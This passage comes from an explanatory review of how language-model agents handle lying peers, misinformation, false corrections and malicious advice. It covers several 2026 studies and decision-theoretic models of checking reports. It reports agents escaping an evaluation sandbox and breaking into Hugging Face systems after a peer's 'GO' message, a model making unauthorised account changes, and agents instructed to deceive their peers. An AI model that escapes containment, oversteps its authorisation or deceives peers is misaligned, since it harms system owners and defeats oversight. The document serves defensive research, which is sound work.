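Grok-4.5 did best of the three models when everyone was honest and worst when the key witness lied, with its share of correct majorities falling by 79 points. A group that combines honest reports well can evidently still be bad at resisting a false one.

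A group can lose its correct majority without any mistake in reasoning. The instructions said that at most one participant might be unreliable. Yan and colleagues found that the lie leaves two coherent endings, one if the key witness is unreliable and one if the other witness to the last move is. Answering "unknown" is therefore reasonable, so some drop in correct majorities was unavoidable. The 43.3% of groups that settled on the false location are better evidence that the agents were too trusting.

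The lie had most of its effect before the agents discussed anything. At the first vote, more than three quarters of the answers were "unknown". Once the agents had read the testimony, the gap between honest and lying runs in the share of correct majorities was already about 85% of its final size. Discussion then strengthened each group's existing leaning, raising the share of correct majorities by 11 points in the honest runs and the share of false majorities by 16 points in the lying runs.

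### How far the lie travelled

In every puzzle, a second witness also saw the last move and always reported it honestly, so the truth was available throughout the discussion. Yan and colleagues found that the three remaining agents cited both witnesses at similar rates. But the share of their statements that cited the liar and agreed with her about the location reached 70.7%, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness.

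The researchers also measured how many steps each testimony travelled. A statement that cites the testimony directly is one step away, and a statement that cites that statement is two steps away. Among agents whose statements traced back to only one of the two testimonies, the average distance by the last round was 1.3 steps for the true testimony and 2.7 steps for the false one. Agents relying on the lie were increasingly citing one another instead of the witness, which adds no evidence because relays of a single report aren't independent.

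Hearing the true testimony often did not correct agents that had relied on the false one. By the next round, 83% of the agents that at first relied only on the true testimony had also taken up the false one, while only 38% of those that at first relied on the false one had also taken up the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents that cited both voted for the true location.

### Removing the liar, or adding observers

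Yan and colleagues then ran a version, with GPT-5.5 only, in which the key witness left right after testifying and took no part in the discussion or final vote. When the witness said nothing useful before leaving, the other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 puzzles, so they had enough evidence without the witness. When the witness gave false testimony before leaving, they reached a correct majority in only 37.

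The group voted in much the same way when the liar stayed for the discussion, although the liar's presence led more agents to cite the lie. After the liar had gone, honest agents passed it on. In the last round, 273 of them still cited the liar's testimony, and 197 of those agreed with it. A group that expels a lying peer therefore also has to find the conclusions that rest on the lie, which requires a record of where each conclusion came from.

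Another experiment added three observers that had seen none of the moves. Observers that only read the transcript reached a correct majority in 32 runs, about the same as the participants' 31. But they reached a false majority in only 18 runs, versus the participants' 51, even though they needed just two votes out of three for a majority. When observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones also became rarer.

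The observers cited both testimonies but seldom sided with either. This caution helps only when doing nothing is safe, such as when a group that can't agree leaves the originals alone.

### When nobody means to deceive

A false premise can also enter a group through an agent that has read something untrue and believes it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using MINT, a collection of 10,278 misleading passages written by language models. One passage accompanies the question of which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage emphasizes a country with the code 856.

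The researchers tested three open-weight models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on factual questions like this one, moral judgements and fill-in-the-blank commonsense questions. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages, true or false, nearly always changed it by 6 points or less. Whether the passage read like rumour, satire or propaganda also made little difference.

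In the group experiments, three agents discussed a question after none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. None had been told to mislead the others. A group in which only one agent has read the passage will usually look robust even without discussion, because the other two can outvote it, so a good result doesn't show that discussion helped. Suppose an agent answers a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time, or 30% of the time after reading the passage. If three such agents answer separately and the majority decides, the group will be right 90% of the time when none has read it, 74% when one has, 43% when two have, and 22% when all three have.

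Becker and colleagues therefore compared each discussion with three independent answers from the same model, keeping the number of exposures to the passage equal. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the discussions were when they ended in a vote, with each range covering the three models.

| Agents that read the false passage | Factual questions | Moral judgements | Commonsense questions |
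|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to +2 | −1 to +2 | −2 to +4 |
| 1 | −4 to +1 | −12 to −7 | −8 to −2 |
| 2 | −1 to +19 | +14 to +21 | −7 to +14 |
| 3 | +6 to +18 | +11 to +24 | −7 to +10 |

With one misinformed agent, discussion never helped significantly, and on moral questions it made all three models less accurate. The misinformed agent could persuade the others during discussion, but would have been outvoted in a simple majority vote. Discussion helped mainly when most of the group had read the misleading passage, and even then it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Groups in which all three agents had read the passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't.

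### Why the misinformed agent has influence

The misinformed agents weren't especially persuasive. Becker and colleagues measured how often an agent that hadn't read the passage, after disagreeing with a peer in the first turn, had switched to that peer's answer by the second. It switched to a misinformed peer's answer in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and task, and to another uninformed peer's answer in 26% to 71%. Part of the difference arises because an uninformed dissenter is usually right.

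A misinformed agent has more influence overall because it disagrees with its peers more often, which gives it many more chances to persuade them. It disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent.

The misinformed agent's place in the speaking order mattered too. Agents that had disagreed with it adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first in each turn, but in 24% to 62% when it spoke last, possibly because the agents work on a shared draft and the last speaker writes the version that the next turn starts from. In earlier runs the misinformed agent always spoke last, and for two of the models it seemed far more persuasive than its peers on factual questions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers randomized its place in the order.

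The last speaker has even more influence if the group adopts that speaker's final answer, a rule Becker and colleagues call consensus. On moral questions, voting was more accurate than consensus for every model when one agent was misinformed, but consensus did about as well as voting or better when three were.

### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One was a sentence telling every agent that any extra information might be wrong and should be checked against the agent's own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the sentence improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. When only one agent had read it, the sentence helped if the other two weren't already outvoting that agent. The sentence did no measurable harm when the passage was true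 or absent, so a developer can include it without knowing which information is reliable.

The warning gives the agents a reason to use what they already know. An agent that knows Cambodia's calling code can reject a misleading passage about it. But an agent can't tell from general knowledge whether last night's backup finished, so in that case a warning can only make it more doubtful.

The other remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that read the discussion and listed claims that the question itself didn't support. In tests with one misinformed agent in the group, the verifier changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 and 8 points. The agents received its list only after they had settled on their solutions. Becker and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to be part of the discussion itself. Singh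 and Pawar's checks similarly worked best before other agents had built on the error.

### Lying and relaying

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether falsehood spreads better than truth. In TIDE, agents sided with the liar far more often than with the honest witness. In MINT, giving one agent a true passage on a commonsense question produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none.

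A likely explanation is that the agents in MINT could often judge an answer for themselves, while those in TIDE had little besides testimony to go on. Agents that already have a view can be hard to persuade. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models debated questions of political and social opinion and ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The agents in TIDE mostly started with no answer, and the first testimony they read had the most influence on their final answers.

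Neither study shows what lying adds to the effect of a false report, because neither had a liar and an honestly mistaken agent make the same statement. The runs in which the liar leaves come closest. An honest witness with a faulty memory could have given the same testimony, and the other agents would have had the same evidence. The fall from 93 correct majorities to 37 therefore measures the effect of a key witness's false report once honest agents start to relay it, whatever the witness intended.

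Lying probably mainly affects which false report the group hears and how long its source defends it. The liar in TIDE held crucial evidence, named a location that other agents' honest reports partly supported, and had instructions to keep to one story for three rounds. The misinformed agents in MINT had no such plan. On moral questions, the share of them giving the wrong answer fell from 53–64% at first to 31–47% by the third turn.

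Groups can go wrong in similar ways even when nobody plants a falsehood. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify the errors in 3,211 discussions that had ended in a wrong answer. Many failures emerged in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers and began to agree too early. In a sample of 500 successful discussions, 91% also contained at least one error. Successful and failed discussions differed more in whether the agents recovered from their errors. A mistaken framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 75% to 36%.

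The size of the effects in TIDE and MINT may not carry over to working systems. TIDE uses artificial puzzles, and it tested GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 with low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-v4-pro with reasoning turned off. More reasoning might have exposed more of the lies. MINT's group experiments used only passages that two other language models had judged to support a wrong answer. On moral and commonsense questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the remaining ones. All the models in MINT were open-weight, and in both studies every member of a group ran on the same model, so the members probably shared weaknesses. The agents also had no record of their peers' past accuracy, which would have given them some basis for trusting one peer over another.

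## Can language models tell a reliable source from an unreliable one?

In TIDE, agents often sided with the lying witness although an honest one contradicted her. Perhaps they couldn't tell which report was more doubtful, or perhaps they could but didn't use that ability when deciding what to believe. A more capable model might solve the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile for people despite the risk of being misinformed. Vigilant listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the message is consistent with itself and with what they already know. An agent is judging the source when it asks whether its peer can see the backup server or needs the disk space. If the peer claims to have copied 4,000 files from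 a folder that holds 300, the agent can reject the claim regardless of who made it. Sperber and colleagues argue that the main problem with what others tell us is their interests and honesty, more than their competence.

### Sensitivity and bias

A vigilant listener has to accept true reports as well as reject false ones, so a test of vigilance needs to measure the share of each that the listener accepts. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, converts these two shares into measures of sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the listener tells true claims from false ones. Bias (c) is how reluctant it is to accept any claim, so a negative value means that it accepts claims readily.

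d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.84 for 20%. The theory assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the listener, which is higher on average for true claims. It also assumes that the listener accepts a claim if this conviction passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average conviction for true claims and for false ones. Bias is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages.

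Suppose models A and B both reject 90% of lies. A test that used only lies would rate them equally, but their sensitivity is very different:

| Invented model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |

Models B and C are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but B accepts few lies because it rejects almost everything, while C accepts almost everything. A warning that made C respond like B would cut the share of lies C accepts from 80% to 10% without changing its sensitivity.

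### Correction and manipulation

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and bias in seven models. They gave each model exam-style questions and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then disagreed, pushing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. The user might simply disagree, repeat the demand, claim expertise or cite a textbook without saying what was in it. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

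The table shows how often each model adopted the user's answer.

| Model | Expertise claimed: user right / wrong | d′ | Textbook cited: user right / wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 56% / 5% | 1.72 | 70% / 14% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% / 7% | 1.75 | 67% / 14% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90% / 75% | 0.62 | 86% / 78% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88% / 66% | 0.75 | 91% / 81% | 0.44 |
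| Ministral 3 3B | 88% / 62% | 0.84 | 86% / 74% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% / 82% | 0.48 | 93% / 97% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 97% | unreliable | 98% / 96% | unreliable |

Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished valid corrections from invalid ones well, and they still rejected many valid ones. Llama yielded so often that its sensitivity can't be estimated. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to yield and reduced the sensitivity of four. Stronger wording had little effect.

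These figures may overstate how well the models recognise valid corrections. The questions a model gets wrong may be harder for it than those it gets right, so it may be less confident in its wrong answers. That lower confidence alone could make it accept corrections more often when the user is right.

Basta and colleagues also tried telling models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When users claimed expertise, this instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong answers from 97% to 11%, but it also cut acceptance of right answers from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more reluctant to accept either kind of answer, and it got no better at telling them apart.

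Models that gave way on exam questions didn't always take unauthorised actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made or claimed to make an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. The models had a clear rule and a trusted message to check, neither of which they had for the exam questions. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user had claimed some authority. The experiment tested only one kind of request, so it doesn't show that such rules work everywhere.

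Only some of this carries over from users to peers. A peer can also claim expertise, repeat itself or cite a document that the agent can't open, and researchers can measure the agent's response in the same way. But models may yield less to another agent than to a user, because training on human preferences tends to make them agree with users. The tested models also started with their own answers, and an agent without one, like most of those in TIDE, may be easier to mislead.

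### Impossible statistics

A model with low sensitivity may be unable to judge a claim, or it may be able to but fail to do so. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) distinguished these possibilities by showing models the same claim alone and among other sources. They ran over a million trials with six models: three versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, supported its number. Depending on the version, the analyst gave only the number, described a sensible method, added valid or impossible statistics to that description, or used technical jargon that didn't fit the task.

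One impossible claim gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customers. A sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, and one as narrow as the analyst's would take about 8 million customers. When the researchers asked for a statistical review of this claim alone, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. The models criticised all the valid claims too, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Most of the models missed a subtler error, a p-value too small for the experiment to have produced, even when they reviewed that claim alone, and none caught it more than 23% of the time.

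Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence in the chat on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 means it matches the analyst's. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, though the impossible statistics should have earned no extra trust. The jargon had little effect, so the models did respond to some signs of quality, but they responded to how the method sounded rather than to whether the numbers were possible.

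Some models noticed the flaw and used the analyst's estimate anyway. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%, with an interval 0.06 points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the interval was suspicious and that "something seems off", but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52–55%, an influence of about 0.86.

In the customer trials with impossible statistics, the three Claude models questioned the numbers in 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. These rates imply that each model questioned the statistics and withheld its endorsement in only about 5% to 15% of trials.

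The models may usually not have checked the numbers. Pradhan and Goley trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate valid from impossible statistics in Qwen and OLMo. When a model was given the claim alone, probes trained on one subject averaged about 0.87 on another, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. A probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, but this result suggests that the models weren't detecting the flaw and then disregarding it.

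Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows the influence of an analyst who disagreed with everyone else.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
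| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

They conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because the models that came to trust impossible statistics much less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures support this but also show that discernment improved somewhat. Without the checklist, valid statistics gave the analyst at most 0.10 more influence than impossible ones. With it, the difference was 0.11 to 0.28, and it grew for all six models. An agent would rarely have such a checklist, though, since writing one requires knowing in advance what a liar will get wrong.

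### Advice from another model

A real attack prompted *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of influence between agents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

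In the study, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, attempted three kinds of task: finding a safe game download among malicious websites, picking the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, and choosing which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent advice at every step and was instructed either to help or to mislead. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

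The agents solved 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. Being good at a task gave little protection, since success without advice did not significantly predict success against a malicious adviser.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal) before acting. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser too readily to do so. The averages show that the agents had useful information about which advice was bad, though not that an agent recognized the particular advice that misled it as bad.

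To make agents use this information, Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program that puts three questions to the model in separate conversations:

1. What action does the advice recommend?
2. How good is that action? (The model doesn't see the advice itself.)
3. What would the model do without advice?

The harness uses the ratings to update an estimate of how helpful the adviser is, starting at 0.5. If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when this estimate exceeds the model's usual success rate on the task. The researchers compared the harness with a short warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct.

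| Set-up | Solved, malicious adviser | Solved, helpful adviser | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Advice, no safeguard | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Advice with a warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Advice with the harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |

The harness protects much better than the warning, but mostly by ignoring the adviser. If advisers were helpful half the time, an agent that never listened would do about as well. Under the harness's settings, one rating can raise the adviser's estimate from 0.5 to at most 0.75, so a model that succeeds 71% of the time alone will follow a new adviser only if it rates the action above about 0.9.

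The ratings are more useful with a lower threshold. Robinson and colleagues tried 0.5, which in the listing and code tasks, where the agent makes a single decision, amounts to following any advice rated above 0. Averaged over these two types of task, agents then solved 57% with a malicious adviser and 97% with a helpful one. The mean of the two figures is 77%, compared with 67% without advice and 63% when agents took advice with no safeguard. There were only 20 such tasks, but the models' own ratings evidently helped once they determined whether agents followed the advice. The same threshold worked badly for web navigation, where the models rated even good steps at only 0.05 on average.

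### Stated trust

An agent's statements about whether it trusts a peer poorly predict its behaviour. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired copies of three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They built trust between the copies through three rounds of small talk, a scripted friendly conversation, or an instruction describing an existing relationship. They measured this trust with a questionnaire designed for human couples, with investment games, and by having one copy try to persuade the other on contentious questions.

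The persuader used the same argument for a given question whether or not the two copies had built trust, yet each way of building trust made persuasion more successful overall. Small talk is no evidence that an argument is sound, and a liar can engage in it as easily as an honest peer. The experiment shows that building trust made the other copy more willing to accept claims. It can't show whether that copy became better or worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones, because the questions had no agreed answers.

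Across the different ways of building trust, the questionnaire, the games and persuasion were weakly or strongly negatively correlated with one another. For example, DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed, but small talk made it especially easy to persuade. Buyl and colleagues suspect that stated trust reflects a tendency to please the other party. They also found that telling a model it was talking to another AI did not by itself increase its trust.

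Robinson and colleagues got more informative answers when they asked about the advised action instead of the adviser. A model can use the task in front of it to assess an action, but it has little basis for judging whether to trust a pleasant stranger.

### Detecting a bad report and acting on it

When models can recognise a flaw, their main weakness is that they often don't use that ability. In studies by Pradhan and Goley and by Robinson and colleagues, models could often identify a bad claim when asked about it directly, but then relied on similar claims during other tasks. Sonnet flagged a suspicious interval and used the number anyway. In most reasoning traces, though, the models never questioned the statistics, and the probes suggest that they often didn't assess them at all. An agent therefore needs a step that makes it evaluate a report, and a rule that lets the result change its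 decision.

Models also have trouble detecting errors. Most missed the impossible p-value even when looking for errors. In a box-pushing puzzle that Robinson and colleagues also tried, models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the harness protected them less well than the simple warning did. Basta and colleagues didn't ask the models to assess the users' claims separately, so either weakness could explain the low sensitivity they measured.

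All these tests also gave the model something to examine, such as a number, a listing or a piece of code. An agent told only that the backup is complete has nothing like this to examine, so even a model with perfect judgement would need evidence from outside the report.

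## When should an agent check a report, and what can a check establish?

An agent that can't judge a report from its content can inspect the backup server. This takes effort, and an agent that checked everything would gain little from having peers. Suppose an inspection lowers the agent's utility by 5 and losing the files lowers it by 100. The agent has heard "complete" from a peer with a 10% chance of being a deceiver, so its credence that the backup is complete is 0.87.

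If it deletes the originals straight away, it has a 0.13 chance of losing the files, which is an expected loss of 13. If it first makes a check that always gives the right answer, it pays 5 and never loses them. It should therefore check before acting on the report when:

(1 − credence) × loss > cost of checking

Since 13 is more than 5, the agent should check. The two sides would be equal at a credence of 0.95, which the agent would have if it could rule out deception. So in this example, the check is worth making only because the peer may be lying.

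The rule applies to an agent that would otherwise delete the originals, but the agent could also keep them. Suppose the disk space is worth 10. Keeping the originals wastes that space if the backup is complete, so the expected loss is 0.87 × 10 = 8.7. This is better than deleting without a check but worse than checking. If the space were worth only 2, the expected loss from keeping the originals would be 1.74, and the agent should keep them without checking. When the space is worth 10, the agent should check if its credence is between 0.5 and 0.95, keep the originals without checking if it is lower, and delete them without checking if it is higher.

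### Imperfect checks and waiting

Most real checks sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent can compare file counts at a cost of 1. This catches 80% of incomplete backups but also raises a false alarm for 5% of complete ones. If the agent deletes the originals after a pass and keeps them after a fail, its expected cost is the price of the check, plus the losses from missed failures, plus the space wasted by false alarms:

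1 + (0.13 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.87 × 0.05 × 10) ≈ 4.0

This is slightly cheaper than the full inspection. A pass raises the agent's credence to 0.97. The remaining expected loss is about 3, which is too little to justify the full inspection as well.

A check is worthless if no result would change what the agent does. Without further evidence, deleting the originals is better than keeping them only if the odds of a complete backup are above 10 to 1. Suppose a spot check catches just 10% of incomplete backups and never raises a false alarm. A pass would raise the odds from 6.7 to 7.4, still below 10, so the agent would keep the originals whatever the result. It therefore has no reason to run the check, even if it takes no time or resources.

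Waiting can cost less than checking if the truth may come out anyway. Suppose the storage company has a 50% chance of confirming the backup's status by morning, and holding the originals overnight costs 2. If the agent waits and inspects the server only if it hears nothing, its expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, compared with 5 for inspecting now. In general, waiting is better than checking now if the delay costs less than the check's cost multiplied by the chance of learning the truth without it.

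The agent can also make its action reversible, for example by moving the originals to a folder that empties after a month. If the agent would discover a failed backup within that month nine times out of ten, the expected loss falls from 13 to 1.3, and the inspection is no longer worth 5.

### Random checks as a deterrent

These calculations take the chance of a lie as given, but a peer that expects checks may lie less often. Let g be what the peer gains from an undetected lie and f what it loses from a detected one, both compared with telling the truth. If the agent checks each report with probability p, a lie gains the peer (1 − p)g − pf on average. This is zero when:

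p = g / (g + f)

With g = 1 and f = 4, p is 0.2. Checking one report in five removes the peer's average gain from lying, and checking slightly more often makes the peer lose by lying. Compared with checking every report, checking one in five cuts the agent's average spending on checks from 5 per report to 1.

The peer must not be able to predict which reports the agent will check. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the agent has one check for two reports, and the peer can lie at most once. If the agent checks the first report, the peer can safely lie in the second. If it doesn't, the peer knows the second will be checked. If the peer gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 4 when caught, the agent does best to check the first report with probability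 1/6, and the peer still gains 1/6 on average. If the agent instead checks each report independently with probability 1/5, the peer gains nothing on average by lying, even though the agent makes an average of only 0.4 checks instead of one.

The agent may also be tempted to stop checking once the peer stops lying. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the standard inspection game, the only equilibrium has both sides acting at random, so some violations always occur. An inspector that can commit to a plan in advance does better, according to *Recursive Inspection Games*. A developer could make this commitment by writing the checking rate into the agent's code.

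Random checks deter a peer only if it expects to lose something if caught lying. A peer that the agent will never meet again, or that can return under a new name, may lose nothing. In that case f is 0, and under the formula the agent has to check every report. The agent also has to check more often when the peer has more to gain from lying. If a lie about the originals gains the peer 100 and f is still 4, the agent has to check 96% of such reports.

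Checks that miss some lies deter less. If a check catches only 80% of lies, the required checking rate rises from 20% to 25%. If it catches fewer than 20%, even checking every report won't deter the peer.

Repeated checks help when a false statement stays on record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. But later audits can't recover the originals if the agent deletes them an hour after hearing a lie.

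Checking, however frequent, does not deter honest mistakes or peers that lie regardless of the consequences. Reputation memory had a limited effect in Bhandary and colleagues' game, which suggests that language-model agents may also respond only partly to penalties.

### Asking the peer for proof

The agent can ask the peer to prove its report instead of checking it. Suppose the peer was assigned four folders to back up, and every number of finished folders from 0 to 4 is equally likely. The peer wants the agent to think it finished as many as possible. For each finished folder, it has a receipt from the server, which it can hide but not forge.

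The agent might treat a peer that shows no receipts as having finished two folders, the average. But this reading doesn't last:

1. A peer with three or four finished folders does better by showing its receipts, so silence now means 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1.
2. A peer with two finished folders therefore shows its receipts too, and the average for silence falls to 0.5.
3. A peer with one finished folder now shows its receipt, so silence means that no folder is finished.

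Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that if a seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Likewise, the agent should conclude that a peer that shows two receipts has finished exactly two folders. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the listener's strategy "extreme skepticism" and shows that the speaker's best response is to disclose everything.

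The result holds even when the peer has a motive to exaggerate, which would make cheap talk vague or useless. But the argument requires that the peer has proof and can provide it without effort or expense. The agent must know both of these things, and also which way the peer wants to mislead it.

If proof takes effort to produce, disclosure stops partway. Suppose that showing receipts, however many, is worth the effort to a peer only if it raises the agent's estimate of its finished folders by more than 1.2. When the agent takes silence to mean two folders, only a peer with four shows its receipts. The average among silent peers then falls to 1.5, so a peer with three shows its receipts too. That lowers the average to 1, but a peer with two stays silent because its receipts would raise the estimate by only one folder. The agent therefore can't distinguish a peer that has finished two folders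 from one that has finished none.

A more sceptical agent, one that took silence to mean 0.5 folders from the start, would learn more because a peer with two folders would also show its receipts. But a peer with one never would, because the proof would cost it more than it gained. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is possible only if disclosing never costs more than the disclosed information is worth.

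The argument also fails if the peer may have no proof to show. Suppose the backup is equally likely to be complete or to have failed, and the peer has a record of the outcome 80% of the time. It shows the record if the backup is complete and hides it if the backup failed. The agent then sees no record after 20% of complete backups and all failed ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the agent's credence that the backup is complete from 0.5 to 0.17. If the peer had a record only half the time, silence would lower that credence only to 0.33. A peer that knows of a failure benefits because the agent can't distinguish it from a peer that has no record. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who exploits inconclusive product tests in the same way.

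A developer can remove this excuse by having every backup job issue a receipt automatically. The receipt should include the time, because an old observation may no longer be true. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), informed parties pay to certify fresh observations but not those past a certain age. If the same holds among peers, the agent should suspect that an undated report is old.

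The agent can also ask for claims that are specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the stated weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "The backup is fine" is also too vague, but "The job copied 4,112 files and ended at 02:14" gives the agent details to check against the server.

When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty on something easier to observe. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but can easily tell when it breaks down. A peer could similarly agree to forfeit a deposit if a file later fails to restore. This helps only if the peer cares about the deposit and the agent can collect it. The deposit won't bring back lost files, so it has to deter the lie.

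### What each kind of check establishes

Even a check that works perfectly may answer a different question from the one that matters to the agent.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a signature | Which peer made the report | Whether the peer was honest or correct |
| Tracing provenance | Where the claim began, through whom it passed, and whether several reports share an origin | Whether the original observation was true |
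| Repeating the observation | Whether the claim is true at the time of the check | Whether it will still be true when the agent acts |

The agent gets first-hand evidence about the backup only by repeating the observation, but the other two checks can still affect how much weight the agent should give a report.

Repeating the observation fails if the agent unknowingly reads a source that gets its information from the peer. Suppose the agent opens a status page that shows "complete", but the page only displays what the peer's job sent to it. Given the report, the page would show "complete" whether or not the backup had worked, so the page's likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's credence should stay at 0.87. An agent that mistakes the page for a perfect check will raise its credence to 1 and delete the originals.

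The agent may not know where the page gets its information. If there is a 20% chance that the page repeats the peer's message and an 80% chance that it shows the server's true state, reading it amounts to a check that misses 20% of failures. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the credence to 0.97. Reading the page again adds nothing, because both readings come from the same source.

A better check uses something the peer can't control. For example, the agent can restore some randomly chosen files from the backup and compare them with the originals. If 10% of the files are missing or damaged, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one file in 4,000 is damaged, the same sample has about a 1% chance of finding it. So even when the agent checks the files itself, a sample with no errors is much better evidence that most files are safe than that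 every file is.

### Belief Engine

An agent also needs to record which reports and checks its beliefs are based on. Language-model agents normally keep this information in a long text history, which makes it hard to tell why an agent changed its mind. Two designs from 2026 store beliefs outside the language model and update them using explicit rules.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system for simulating debates. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments for or against a proposition. Another model gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. If a new argument closely resembles an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts. The system then computes the agent's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

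log-odds = sum of ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

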